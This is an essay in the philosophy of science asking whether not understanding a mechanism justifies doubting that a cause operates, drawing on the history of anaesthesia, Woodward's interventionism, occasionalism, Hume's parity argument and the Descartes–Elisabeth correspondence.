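# Does not understanding a mechanism justify doubting that it operates?

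## Whether a process operates and how it operates

People often know that one thing causes another long before they know how. They also often reject a cause because they cannot see how it would work, while accepting others they understand no better. The question of when this is reasonable belongs to the philosophy of science and the theory of argument. It arises wherever an effect is easier to observe than the steps that lead to it, as in medicine and, more recently, in research on artificial neural networks.

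Surgeons used general anaesthetics on patients before anyone could say how the drugs work. *Touch, light, wounding*, a paper on anaesthesia in plants, recounts that on 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to Edward Gilbert Abbott at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and Abbott had a tumour removed from his neck without pain. Crawford Long had already used ether as a general anaesthetic in 1842, according to *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia* (Perkins-McVey, 2026). More than 300 million patients a year now receive a general anaesthetic, according to a *Lancet* figure cited in *Windows to Consciousness*. But *The volatile anesthetic isoflurane causes global suppression of neuronal activity*, a study of nematode worms, reports that there is still no consensus on what the inhaled drugs do to molecules and cells.

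Researchers have proposed several theories of how ether works. By 1847 Ernst von Bibra and Emil Harless had etherised animals, found less fat than usual in their brains and more in their livers, and concluded that ether acts by dissolving brain fat. Chemists had been extracting fats from brains since 1811, which Perkins-McVey argues made fat the natural place to look. In 1901 Meyer and Overton published a better clue: the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oily solvents, the less of it a patient needs. This suggested that the drugs work by disturbing the fatty membranes of cells. But the correlation is only approximate, and *Inhaled Anesthetics* points out that many fat-soluble molecules are not anaesthetics. Researchers then turned to proteins, and later to circuits of neurons. None of these changes in theory gave surgeons a reason to doubt that ether works.

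A process is whatever leads from a cause to its effect, whether or not anyone knows the steps. An operation claim is a claim that a cause produces an effect, without specifying how. For example, inhaling ether stops patients from feeling surgery. A mechanism claim is a claim that a cause produces its effect by a particular mechanism, for example that ether stops patients from feeling surgery *by dissolving fat in the brain*. In 1847 there was already good evidence for the operation claim about ether, but the mechanism claim was wrong.

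Claims that a process operates also need careful wording. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, warns that a patient who neither responds during surgery nor remembers it afterwards may still have had some experience during it. "Ether stops patients responding and remembering" is therefore better supported than "ether abolishes all experience", though neither claim mentions a mechanism.

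A claim about how a process operates can never be more probable than the claim that it operates, because the first includes the second. If ether works by dissolving fat, then ether works. But researchers often know a great deal about the parts of a possible mechanism without knowing whether those parts produce the effect. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* gives an example. Anaesthetics such as propofol are known to bind to many different receptors, the proteins on nerve cells that respond to chemical signals. It is much less certain whether the binding at each particular receptor helps to put the patient under, although according to the paper it is highly improbable that only one of them matters. The claim that binding at a particular receptor causes unconsciousness is a further claim about whether a process operates, and it needs evidence beyond the fact that propofol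 binds there.

### Showing that a cause makes a difference

The way to establish an operation claim without knowing the mechanism is to change the cause and see whether the effect changes, provided that the change is of the right sort. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets it out. Roughly, C causes E if an intervention on C would change E. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor, with the others held fixed, to see whether the effect changes. (Woodward's own definition does not require a human hand. A natural event that meets the same conditions will do.)

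A barometer shows why the kind of change matters. Low readings precede storms because low air pressure causes both. A low reading is therefore a reason to expect a storm, unless someone has pushed the needle down with a finger, which cuts the link between the needle and the air. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this difference with a "do" operator. P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm), whereas P(storm | do(low reading)) is equal to P(storm), so the reading does not cause the storm. Moving the needle by hand can still mislead if the experimenter checks the air pressure first and sets the needle to match it, because the readings will then still predict storms.

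Woodward therefore sets four conditions on an intervention, which ether can illustrate. The surgeon's decision, and nothing else, must settle whether the patient inhales it. The decision must not affect the patient's pain by some other route, as it would if the ceremony of treatment were itself soothing. Whatever causes the decision must not itself affect the pain, as it would if surgeons reserved ether for the patients they judged most stoical. Finally, the other causes of insensibility must stay the same. Perkins-McVey notes that English physicians were giving ether together with opium as early as 1840. Nobody could have told from that combination alone what the ether contributed.

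These conditions concern how the decision relates to the cause and to other causes of the effect, not what happens between the inhaling and the insensibility. An experimenter can therefore recognise an intervention on C without knowing how C is connected to E. If she had to know that first, no experiment could ever discover a connection. Once the conditions hold, the size of the effect is the value E takes when the intervention sets C one way, minus the value it takes when the intervention sets C the other way, in the same circumstances.

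Morton's demonstration met the conditions only loosely, because it involved one patient and no second patient had the same operation without ether. But every earlier operation served as a rough comparison, and a writer in the *Lancet* in 1824 had described screaming patients to whom each added moment seemed an hour. The effect of ether was so large, and surgeons could repeat it with so many patients, that expectation or the choice of patients could explain little of it. Claude Bernard later anaesthetised plants, in experiments he published in 1878. Plants have no expectations about treatment, so a placebo effect could not explain what happened to them, although a plant that stops responding is not the same as a patient who sleeps through surgery.

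Some philosophers think that Woodward's account counts too many things as causes. On the theories of Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, a cause must be linked to its effect by a continuous process that carries energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity. A gardener who fails to water a plant does not cause its death on these theories, since nothing passes from her to the plant. On Woodward's account she does, because watering would have saved it. This disagreement matters less here, because even Salmon and Dowe, who require a connecting process, do not require anyone to know what it is.

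A harder objection to answer is that experimenters need background knowledge to judge whether the four conditions hold, and some of that knowledge is about mechanisms. For example, they cannot rule out a placebo effect without some idea that expectations affect pain. This is true, but the knowledge they need is about other ways the effect could be produced. They can have plenty of it and know nothing about how C produces E.

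### What a mechanism is

Philosophers define mechanisms in many ways, but most can accept the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Put simply, a mechanism is the parts, activities and organisation through which a cause produces its effect. The encyclopedia's example is the greenhouse effect. The parts are the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere, with its carbon dioxide, methane and other gases. The activities are what these parts do: the sun emits mostly visible and ultraviolet light, which passes through the air; the Earth, being much cooler, emits infrared; and the greenhouse gases absorb infrared. The organisation is that the atmosphere surrounds the Earth, so outgoing heat has to pass through the gases. If the same gases were locked in tanks underground, there would be no greenhouse effect, though every part would still exist and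 carbon dioxide would still absorb infrared.

Such an account goes further than naming a cause. Smoking explains a case of lung cancer, in one sense, even for someone with no idea what smoke does to cells. Woodward has used explanations of this sort against philosophers who tie explanation closely to mechanisms. His criticism, as Waskan reports it in *Mechanistic explanation at the limit*, is that they cannot make sense of such explanations without borrowing from his own theory. The encyclopedia answers by separating two tasks. Citing smoking places the cancer in a causal history, and describing the damage to cells reveals the inner workings. Someone can do the first without being able to do the second.

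Mechanisms also need not look like machines. In the seventeenth century "mechanism" tended to mean bodies pushing on other bodies, and a person who still expects this may fail to recognise other kinds of mechanism. Modern definitions allow for chance, feedback loops and parts scattered throughout a system. The search for mechanisms also has to stop somewhere. If a causal relation is fundamental, it has no mechanism by definition, so the failure to find one is not due to ignorance.

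Neural networks are unusual in that their parts and activities can be fully known when their organisation is not. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to further units. Programmers write that arithmetic, but they do not write the weights or any rules for the task. A training procedure typically starts with random weights, measures how far the network's output is from the desired output on a batch of examples, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps many times. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights or more. Anyone who has the file of weights can read them all and repeat the whole calculation for any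 input, so the parts and activities are completely known at the finest grain. But the file does not show how they are organised at a scale that would explain anything: where one working part ends and the next begins, which weights work together, what they compute between them, and which of them matter for the answer in question. A physiologist with a list of every molecule in Abbott's brain would have had much the same problem.

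A system is opaque when people can observe its behaviour but neither its users nor its makers can follow how it works. A large neural network is opaque in this sense even when nothing about it is secret.

### Four ways of not knowing

"We don't know how it works" can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal as reasons for doubt.

A person may not understand a mechanism that other people do. Most people who have never studied the greenhouse effect could not explain why greenhouse gases absorb infrared but let visible light through. This gap in their education is almost no evidence about whether the effect occurs.

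Sometimes nobody understands how a process works, and few people have tried to find out. This was true of ether anesthesia in the autumn of 1846, and it is true of most of the specific behaviors of a newly trained neural network. With so little research done, we would expect to lack an explanation whether or not the process operates.

Sometimes nobody understands how a process works even after a thorough search. Anaesthetics are close to this case today, although researchers partly understand them. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* (Yin, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reviews dozens of experiments in which researchers switched groups of neurons on or off and timed how fast animals lost consciousness. The results do not fit together neatly. Stimulating dopamine neurons in one region of the midbrain delays the onset of sevoflurane anaesthesia, yet damage to the same region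 made no significant difference to the onset with isoflurane, a related drug. A failed search can count against a process, and how much it counts depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the process were real. With anaesthetics it counts for very little, because there is an enormous amount of direct evidence that they work.

Finally, what we know may imply that the process cannot happen. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out every mechanism by which an engine could put out more energy than it takes in. This case, an excluded mechanism, hardly belongs with the others, because the doubt comes from knowledge. But people say "I don't see how that could work" in all these cases, which makes it easy to mistake a gap in one's own reading for something physics rules out.

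Logicians have names for the arguments that confuse these situations. An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true, or true because nobody has proved it false. An argument from incredulity concludes that a claim is false because the speaker cannot imagine how it could be true. John Locke, who gave the argument from ignorance its Latin name in 1690, meant something narrower by it. In a passage quoted in ICAR's *Argument From Ignorance*, he describes a debater who demands that his opponent either accept the proof offered or produce a better one. Locke replies that the opponent's lack of a better proof does not show that the debater's proof is good. Anyone who accepted the fat-dissolving theory in 1847 because it had no rival made this mistake.

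Textbooks list both arguments as fallacies, and both do fail as proofs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it really is, and by that definition a weak reason presented as weak is not a fallacy. Hinton (2018) distinguishes the argument from ignorance as a failed deduction from the same argument as defeasible reasoning, which supports a conclusion provisionally and can be overturned by further evidence. As defeasible reasoning, the argument may be perfectly good. For example, a nurse who counts the sponges after an operation and finds none missing can conclude from this absence of evidence that none is inside the patient, because the count would have revealed a missing sponge. A colleague who never counted also has no evidence of a missing sponge, but he can't draw the same conclusion from that.

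The difference between them is the premise "if it were so, we would know". *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* reports that theorists generally accept arguments from ignorance when a premise of that kind holds, and argues that some don't need one to be cogent. Acquittal for lack of proof does seem to work without one. The court need not suppose that guilt would have come to light, because it is following a rule about how to treat the accused, and that rule doesn't settle whether he is guilty.

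Incredulity deserves a hearing because there may be an argument behind it. An engineer who says she cannot see how a bridge would hold may be summarizing a calculation, so it is worth asking her for it. If she has one, the argument rests on the calculation rather than on what she can imagine. Without one, her failure to imagine the bridge standing counts for about as much as anyone else's.

Another way to test such a doubt is to ask what else it would rule out. Suppose a physician in 1847 refused to use ether because nobody could say how it acted, but kept prescribing opium, whose action was just as mysterious. If his reason were good, it would count against both drugs. This is a parity argument, which holds that a reason for rejecting one thing applies equally to another that is accepted, so it must count against both or neither. The physician might fairly answer that opium had been used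 for centuries and ether only for months, but he would then be relying on the evidence that each drug works and would have given up his objection about the mechanism. David Hume had made an argument of the same form a century earlier, against philosophers who denied that bodies act on one another.

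## The occasionalists' arguments from ignorance and Hume's reply

The philosophers Hume was answering thought that when one billiard ball strikes another, God, not the first ball, moves the second. Their view is called occasionalism because they took the collision to be only the occasion on which God acts, under general laws he has set for himself. They often took the same view of minds, holding that when a person wills to raise her arm, God raises it. Nicolas Malebranche, the French priest whose *Search after Truth* (1674–75) made the doctrine famous, held that God is the only true cause and that created things are at most "occasional causes".

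The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Occasionalism* calls Malebranche's view global because it denies causal power to every created thing. Local occasionalists deny it to only some. The physician Louis de la Forge, for example, seems to have denied that bodies cause anything while allowing that minds produce their own ideas. The encyclopedia also describes two rival positions, held by religious philosophers who gave created things more causal power. Conservationists held that God keeps a fire in existence and the fire then boils the water by itself. Concurrentists held that God and the fire boil the water together, both acting directly. Nobody in this dispute doubted that God has causal power, and Hume's reply depends on that.

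An occasionalist can accept the result of every experiment with billiard balls. If God's law is that a ball moves when another strikes it, then pushing the first ball will set the second in motion, and holding the first one back will leave the second where it is. On Woodward's account of causation, that is enough to make the first ball a cause. The occasionalist accepts the pattern but denies that the first ball has any power to move the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Occasionalism* compares an occasional cause to a placebo, an inert pill without which the patient would not improve, or would improve less often. Since no such experiment could settle the matter, both sides had to argue from what we do and don't understand about causes.

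Occasionalism is much older than Descartes, though textbooks often present it as a desperate attempt to explain how an immaterial mind, as he conceived it, could move a material body. Islamic theologians of the Ash'arite school were developing the doctrine in the tenth century, partly to leave room for miracles. And La Forge did not think that minds and bodies posed a special problem. He wrote that it is no harder to conceive how a mind moves a body than how one body moves another. His readers could take this as a reason to accept that minds move bodies, or to doubt that bodies move each other.

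### Doing what one does not know how to do

The Dutch philosopher Arnold Geulincx put one of the occasionalists' arguments into a single line of Latin: *quod nescis quomodo fiat, id non facis*, or "what you do not know how to do, you do not do". It first appeared in a physics dissertation of 1663. In a later work he used it to find the source of thoughts that come to us unbidden. I do not produce them, he reasoned, so something else must, and whatever does so must know how. Bodies know nothing, so bodies do not produce them. He then applied the principle to the sun and to fire, which don't know how to heat or give light and therefore do neither. Written out for the movement of an arm, the argument runs:

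1. Nothing causes an effect unless it knows how that effect comes about.
2. A person who raises her arm does not know how the movement comes about. She can't say which nerves and muscles it needs, or how to set them going.
3. So she does not cause her arm to rise.
4. Something causes it, and God alone has the required knowledge.
5. So God causes it.

According to the physiology of Malebranche's day, moving an arm required sending "animal spirits" (a fine fluid) down particular nerves into particular muscles, which then swelled and contracted. Malebranche pointed out that people who have never heard of nerves still move their arms, some with more skill than the best anatomists. He concluded that people will the movement and that only God knows how to carry it out.

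The example is some fifteen centuries older than Malebranche. Scribano, in *Quod nescis quomodo fiat, id non facis*, traces it to a short work on the formation of the fetus by the Greek physician Galen. Galen knew from dissecting animals that a body has more than three hundred voluntary muscles, and he asked how a small child who hears the word "bread" can repeat it at once without knowing where to put the tongue or which muscles put it there. He found no answer. The suggestion that each muscle is itself an animal that obeys our wishes seemed incredible to him. He also objected to the idea that a single soul both forms the body and moves it, because the soul that rules us appears not to know the parts that obey it.

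Galen never defended the assumption that whatever moves a muscle must know about the muscle. Scribano attributes it to his belief that an intelligent designer was at work everywhere in living bodies, which led him to look for knowledge behind every movement. Geulincx did not defend the assumption either, calling it self-evident. Medieval philosophers in Europe had no access to Galen's text, which first appeared in Latin in the 1530s. The argument then appears in Tommaso Campanella in 1620 and in the French physician Pierre Chanet in 1643. Scribano suspects that Malebranche took it from Chanet, not Geulincx. This history does not show that the assumption is false, but it gives readers little reason to accept it unless they already believe that intelligence directs every movement in nature.

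Geulincx offered one illustration. He wrote that we rightly think we can't give off light as the sun does, and that we think so because we don't know how it is done. That seems to be the wrong reason, since physicists now know a good deal about how the sun makes light and still can't give off light as it does.

The principle is also hardest to believe when applied to the sun and fire. It has some appeal for agents who act on purpose, since it is odd to say that someone intentionally did something she had no conception of. But fire has no purposes, so it is hard to see why its ignorance should matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the historian Steven Nadler's suggestion that Geulincx and others modeled all causation on God's willing and, because God knows what he is doing, expected any real cause to know too. But they did not expect created things to resemble God in every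 respect. They agreed that a stone is a real substance although it knows nothing, so they needed a further reason to deny that it could be a real cause. If the principle covers only minds, fire may well cause heat, and the argument no longer shows that God does everything.

Even for minds, much depends on how detailed the knowledge has to be. A woman raising her arm knows that she is raising it. If that is enough, she meets the condition and the argument fails. Malebranche needs her to know every nerve and every particle of the fluid, but he has no obvious reason for setting the standard there except that his conclusion requires it. His remark about anatomists does not help him. If knowing the nerves enabled people to move their arms, anatomists should have some advantage. They have none, as we would expect if such knowledge had nothing to do with moving an arm.

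Descartes had already rejected the demand for detailed knowledge. In 1648 Antoine Arnauld objected that the mind is unaware of directing the animal spirits into the nerves, and so does not seem to direct them. Descartes replied that the mind is aware of its own part, which is to incline towards a movement. He added that the rest follows from the arrangement of the body, which the mind may know nothing about. His theory of animals also required this answer, because he thought that animals were machines that moved without any understanding, which would be impossible if every movement required a cause that knew how to bring it about.

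Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, published a century after that exchange, used the same facts that had impressed Galen. He noted that the will moves the arm only indirectly, by first acting on muscles, nerves and perhaps something smaller, none of which we intend or know about. We can move our tongue and fingers but not our heart or liver, and we learn only from experience which parts we can move. A man whose leg has just become paralysed tries to move it and feels as able to as before. Hume concluded that we have no inner awareness of the power by which we move our limbs, but not that we don't move them. He wrote that we know from common experience that our limbs follow our will, as we know other natural events.

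The ignorance in Geulincx's argument belongs to the supposed cause. His reason for denying that fire heats was that fire does not understand itself, not that philosophers fail to understand fire. When a person moves an arm, the supposed cause and the puzzled observer are the same person, so this difference is easy to overlook, but it matters for Hume's reply.

### Causes that must have their effects

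Malebranche's other main argument turns on the observer's understanding. It is short:

1. A true cause is one whose necessary connection with its effect the mind perceives.
2. The mind perceives such a connection in only one case: between God's will and what God wills.
3. So only God is a true cause.

For Malebranche, a necessary connection is one whose absence is inconceivable. The theologian al-Ghazālī had argued some six centuries earlier that no such connection links ordinary causes with their effects. Cotton burns when fire touches it, but we can suppose without contradiction that fire touches it and it doesn't burn. Al-Ghazālī said the same of drinking and the quenching of thirst, and of medicine and recovery. Malebranche added that God could always will the opposite. A demon's wanting something to happen does not guarantee it, because it won't happen if God wants it not to.

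Malebranche thought that the mind perceives a necessary connection only between God's will and its effects. He argued that we cannot conceive of an all-powerful being willing a body to move and the body staying still.

Much of this is hard to dispute. Most people today would grant that cotton could fail to burn without contradiction. The problem is the definition of a true cause. Concurrentists accepted that God can override any created thing and still held that created things act when he does not. God plainly does all the work when he overrides a creature, but that is a poor reason to conclude, as Malebranche appears to, that God also does all the work when he does not override it. If a father can hold a door shut against his small son, the boy's push is not always enough to open it. But when the father lets go and the door opens, the boy has still opened it.

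The word "perceives" is also ambiguous. Malebranche might mean that a true cause *has* a necessary connection with its effect, and that nothing but God's will has one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is his real point. But his evidence is that we find no such connection when we examine our ideas of bodies and finite minds. To conclude that there is none, he needs the premise that we would find one if it were there. An Aristotelian such as Avicenna, al-Ghazālī's main target, could deny this premise. He could hold that fire burns dry cotton by its nature, so that anyone who fully understood what fire and cotton are would see that one must burn the other. Our failure to see this would then show only that our idea of fire is incomplete.

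Nicholas of Autrecourt, a fourteenth-century philosopher at Paris, illustrates how little follows from the failure alone. He argued, much as al-Ghazālī had, that we can never infer with certainty the existence of one thing from the existence of another. But he drew no conclusion about what really causes what. The papal court at Avignon made him retract, among other statements, the claim that we do not *evidently know* that anything other than God can be a cause. Malebranche, by contrast, claimed to know that only God is a cause.

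### Hume's parity argument

After a few remarks about whether the occasionalists' theory really flatters God, Hume gave two replies. One was that an argument that ends so far from ordinary experience, however logical its steps may look, should make us suspect that it has carried us beyond the reach of our faculties: "We are got into fairy land, long ere we have reached the last steps". This warning rests on more than incredulity. We trust our ways of reasoning because they have worked on matters we could check, and nobody has checked them on the will of God.

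The other reply is the parity argument. The occasionalists, as Hume tells their story, started from the observation that we have no idea how one body acts on another, and gave the work to God. They then noticed that we have no better idea how body acts on mind or mind on body, and gave that to God as well. Some went on to the mind's control of its own ideas. Each time the same ignorance led to the same conclusion. Hume simply takes one more step:

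1. We do not understand how bodies act on one another.
2. We do not understand how any mind, even a supreme one, acts on itself or on bodies.
3. If failing to understand how a thing acts were a good reason to deny that it acts, we should have to deny it of God as much as of matter.
4. The occasionalists do not deny it of God.
5. So they cannot use our ignorance as a reason to deny it of matter.

That we do not understand how bodies act was common ground. It was where the occasionalists began.

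The claim about minds needs more support, and Hume spent most of the preceding pages giving it. He held that every simple idea is a copy of something we have felt or sensed, so any idea of a mind's power to act would come from our own willing. But when we attend to our willing, we find only that we will something and it happens. The limits of the will are further evidence, since we learn by experience that we control our thoughts better than our passions, and better in the morning than in the evening. We form our idea of the supreme being by reflecting on our own faculties, so if that reflection gives us no insight into power, we have none to apply to him.

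Malebranche had already accepted that we feel an effort when we move an arm and that the feeling shows us no power, but he would have disagreed with Hume about where the idea of God comes from. He argued from the idea of an infinitely perfect being, and he could hardly have drawn the notion of an all-powerful will from human willing, in which he found no power. So he can answer that he rejects bodies as causes because they fail a test that God passes. When we think of one body striking another, we see no reason why the second must move, but when we think of an omnipotent being willing it to move, we see that it must.

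This is a real answer, and Hume's few lines on the subject do not deal with it, but it shows less than Malebranche thinks. "Omnipotent" means that whatever such a being wills comes about, so the connection between its will and the effect is necessary by definition, just as a dog must be an animal. The definition does not explain how willing brings about motion, which is what Hume said we do not know. We can create the same necessity for bodies if we call a thing a "perfect mover" when everything it strikes moves. It is then inconceivable that a perfect mover should strike a ball and the ball stay still, but we still haven't learned how one body moves another. Al-Ghazālī had insisted that the connection between two distinct things is never like the connection between a word and its definition. If that counts against a necessary connection between fire and the burning of cotton, an occasionalist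 should hesitate to rest his whole case on the definition of "omnipotent".

Malebranche can reply that "perfect mover" is an invention, whereas power really belongs to the idea of God and not to the idea of body. The necessary connection then depends on what our idea of matter includes, and he had a separate argument for that.

Geulincx can answer Hume's parity argument more easily. On his principle, a cause must know how it produces its effect. God knows everything, so he qualifies as a cause even though *we* do not understand how he acts. Hume's argument compares our ignorance of matter with our ignorance of God, whereas Geulincx's principle concerns what matter and God themselves know. The parity argument therefore does not affect his principle, though the objections already given do.

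### Matter that has no power to give

Malebranche's argument about matter starts from Descartes's physics, in which a body is nothing but extension, that is, a region of space with a shape, a size and a position that can change. Malebranche argued that all the properties of such a thing consist in relations of distance. A power to move something is not a relation of distance, so he concluded that bodies have no such power. A ball cannot pass motion to another ball, just as it cannot pass on its roundness.

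If someone still says that a body has a power, Malebranche asks what kind of thing this power would be. If it is a separate thing in the body, then that thing acts and the body does not. If it is a property of the body, then extension has a property that is neither shape nor motion, which is impossible if extension is all there is to a body. He also asks the reader to imagine a chair that can move itself. The chair would need a mind to decide which way to go, how fast, and when to start, and without one the power would be useless to it.

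Malebranche claims to know what matter is and to see that its nature leaves no room for power, so he is not arguing from ignorance here. If he is right, what we know excludes the mechanism, just as it excludes an engine that puts out more energy than it takes in. The parity argument does not apply, because the case against bodies would not rest on our ignorance, and there is no matching proof that God consists only of distances.

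According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Occasionalism*, only someone who shares Descartes's view that extension exhausts the nature of body can use this argument. Hume agreed with Malebranche that solidity, extension and motion "never point out any other event which may result from them". But Hume concluded that whatever force drives the world is hidden from us, while Malebranche concluded that the force is not in bodies at all, because he thought bodies had no other properties. Later physics supports Hume on this point, since it gives bodies properties such as mass and electric charge, which are not relations of distance. Once we admit that bodies may have properties we haven't identified, the argument again becomes an argument from ignorance, that bodies have no power because we know of none in them, and parity applies to it.

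It would also have applied only to bodies. For minds Malebranche relied on other arguments, and the most powerful one does not rest on ignorance either. Nearly all theologians of the time agreed that God keeps the world in existence by the same act that created it. But God cannot create an armchair without putting it in a particular place. So at every moment he must put the chair where it is, which leaves nothing for anyone else to do when it moves. Malebranche extended this to the states of minds. Someone who rejects the theology can ignore the argument, but those who accepted the theology, such as Leibniz, had to explain how created things could still contribute, and Hume's remarks about ignorance do not help with that.

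So the parity argument defeats the pattern of reasoning that Hume described, though not all of occasionalism. In that pattern, a philosopher who does not understand how one thing acts attributes its effects to another thing that he understands no better.

### What experience supplies

Hume's parity argument shows only that our ignorance of how a power works counts against both God's power and matter's, or against neither. Hume expected his opponents to keep God's power and therefore to give up their objection to matter's. A thorough sceptic could consistently keep the objection and reject both powers. Autrecourt came close to this position, though he withheld judgment on causes and did not deny them.

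At the start of the second part of his chapter, Hume sums up his search for the tie between cause and effect. He has looked for it in bodies, in the will's command of the body and in the mind's command of itself, and has not found it anywhere. Events seem "conjoined, but never connected", and he comes close to concluding that words such as "power" and "connection" have no meaning.

Hume escapes the difficulty by asking what changes when we see the same thing happen many times. A man who watches one billiard ball strike another for the first time can report only that one event followed the other. After several such collisions, he says that the events are connected, and he expects the second ball to move before it does. The later collisions were just like the first, so he has seen nothing new in the balls, but his mind now passes by habit from one event to the other. Hume thinks that this felt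 habit is the source of our idea of necessary connection.

Hume therefore defines a cause in two ways. The first definition describes constant conjunction in the world. A cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. The second definition describes what happens in our minds. A cause is an object that is followed by another and whose appearance always makes us think of that other. Neither definition mentions a power, and anyone who has watched enough balls collide can apply both without knowing how motion passes between them.

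Constant conjunction is too broad as a definition of causation. A falling barometer may precede every storm without causing any. Hume adds, "in other words", that if the first object had not been, the second never had existed, but this is a different claim, since the storm would have come without the barometer. This second formulation is much closer to Woodward's account, which concerns what would happen if someone changed the supposed cause. Hume's argument, though, needs observed conjunction as a source of evidence, not as a definition. An experimenter who varies the cause herself can get better evidence of the same general sort, still without seeing into the balls.

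This gives Hume a reply to the sceptic, though perhaps not a satisfying one. He agrees that we cannot see why an effect *must* follow from its cause, whether that cause is matter or God. But if we needed to see this before believing in a cause, we would never have a reason to expect bread to nourish us. Experience gives us a different reason, the one people in fact act on, though it falls short of certainty. Hume elsewhere doubted whether reasoning from experience can be justified at all, but those doubts apply equally to every belief about causes, so they give no reason to prefer one cause to another.

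Experience gives us such reasons in the case of matter but not in the case of God. We have seen many balls strike other balls, but nobody has observed a divine act of will and then watched to see whether a ball moved. The occasionalist can rightly say that the collisions fit his theory, but they also fit the theory that balls have a hidden power of their own. The collisions support the operation claim that striking a ball makes it move, without settling what lies behind it.

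Parity alone would not have established even this much, because it removes one reason for rejecting a cause without supplying a reason to accept it. Autrecourt mentions two claims that people in his day accepted from experience, that rhubarb cures cholera and that a magnet attracts iron. Nobody could say how either worked, so a physician who accepted the claim about magnets could not reject the one about rhubarb on that ground. But anyone with a magnet and a nail could see the nail move. A defender of rhubarb would still have had to show that it cured patients who would not have recovered otherwise.

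## Gravity, mind and body, and the demand that a cause be intelligible

Hume's parity argument has no force against someone who claims to know that a cause could not work. Many seventeenth-century philosophers made this stronger claim. They held that a natural cause must be intelligible, meaning that someone could in principle understand how it brings about its effect. They called a supposed cause that failed this test impossible, not just unexplained. They applied the test to the claim that minds without size or shape move bodies, and later to the claim that the sun pulls on planets across empty space.

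### How an unextended mind could move a body

Descartes held that a mind thinks and has no extension, and that a body has extension and does not think. In May 1643 Elisabeth of Bohemia, a princess living in exile in The Hague, asked him how such a mind could move the animal spirits and so produce voluntary actions. Jonathan Bennett put their letters into modern English in *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

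1. How a thing moves depends on the push it receives, on the manner of the push, or on the surface and shape of whatever pushes it.
2. Pushing requires contact, and having a surface or a shape requires extension.
3. The soul, as Descartes describes it, has no extension, and an immaterial thing cannot touch anything.
4. So a soul of that kind cannot move a body.

If Elisabeth's premises are true, what we know about motion rules out every mechanism by which the soul could move the body. Her objection is therefore stronger than an admission that she can't see how the soul does it.

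The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi had raised similar difficulties two years earlier, and he and Descartes argue about them at length in *Objections V and Replies*. Descartes had written that mind and body are "intermingled". Gassendi answered that only things with parts can mingle. If the mind occupies a small part of the brain, it has a size, because that part does. If it occupies a mathematical point, it can't receive messages from the nerves, because the nerves don't all meet at a point. He was also puzzled by how a mind without parts could feel pain, which he understood as something forcing the parts of a body apart.

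Gassendi did not hold every cause to this standard. In the same objections he wrote that no mortal could understand the agent that forms the valves of the heart, or how it makes them work, and he thought this was a good reason to acknowledge a wise first cause.

Descartes replied that Gassendi was wrongly treating the union of mind and body as a mixture of two bodies. He went further in a letter to Claude Clerselier, who translated the objections into French, writing that the whole problem rests on the false and unprovable assumption that two substances with different natures can't act on each other. Many of his opponents believed that heat and weight are things distinct from the hot or heavy body and that they act on it, even though, he argued, a quality differs from a substance more than one substance differs from another.

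Descartes still held that some things cannot cause others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* connects the reply with his principle that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, which implies that a shape could never create a substance. A mind that moves a body satisfies this principle, because it is a substance that changes the state of another substance.

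But the reply to Clerselier does not answer Elisabeth. She claimed that moving a body takes contact or extension, and that a soul which only thinks has neither. As Stencil (2023) points out in *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul*, she never claimed that unlike things can't interact. Similarly, someone can deny that the number seven could hold a door open because of what holding a door open requires, without believing that unlike things never affect each other.

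### The comparison with heaviness

Descartes gave Elisabeth herself a different answer. He wrote that we have a few basic notions, each understood only through itself. We have the notion of extension for bodies, of thought for souls, and of their union for the two together, which includes the soul's power to move the body. We go wrong when we explain one of these through another, for example by picturing the soul as a small object that pushes.

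He then asked her to think about weight. Philosophers commonly took the weight of a stone to be a real quality, distinct from the stone, that carries it towards the centre of the earth. They had no trouble conceiving how this weight moved the stone, even though they didn't imagine it pressing on the stone like a hand. Descartes thought this theory was wrong, but he concluded from its popularity that we have a notion of moving a body without contact, and that this notion properly applies to how the soul moves the body.

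Elisabeth asked why a false idea about weight, that an immaterial cause makes stones fall, should persuade her of anything. Descartes had promised to prove the idea false, and if he succeeded, she might just as well conclude that immaterial causes move nothing. She suspected that people had invented the idea because they did not know what moves stones and, seeing no material cause, supposed an immaterial one.

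Richardson (1982), in *The 'Scandal' of Cartesian Interactionism*, defends Descartes on this point. The old theory of weight made sense, and people learned it was false only by studying falling bodies, so contact can't be part of what the word "cause" means. Richardson adds that asking for an explanation of a force means asking for a more basic force, as when physicists explain magnetism by Maxwell's theory of electrodynamics. So if the soul's power to move the body is basic, Descartes doesn't have to explain how it works.

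This shows that Elisabeth's first premise isn't true by definition, though it could still be true. In every case of motion that she and Descartes thought they could explain, one thing pushed another, and Descartes himself insisted on this for bodies. He shifts the burden of proof, since anyone who calls the soul's action impossible must now defend a general claim about what can move bodies. That is fair, but it gives no reason to think that an unextended soul does move a body. Anyone can call a relation basic. If an astrologer said that the planets affect our marriages by a basic power, we would still want evidence that the planets affect marriages.

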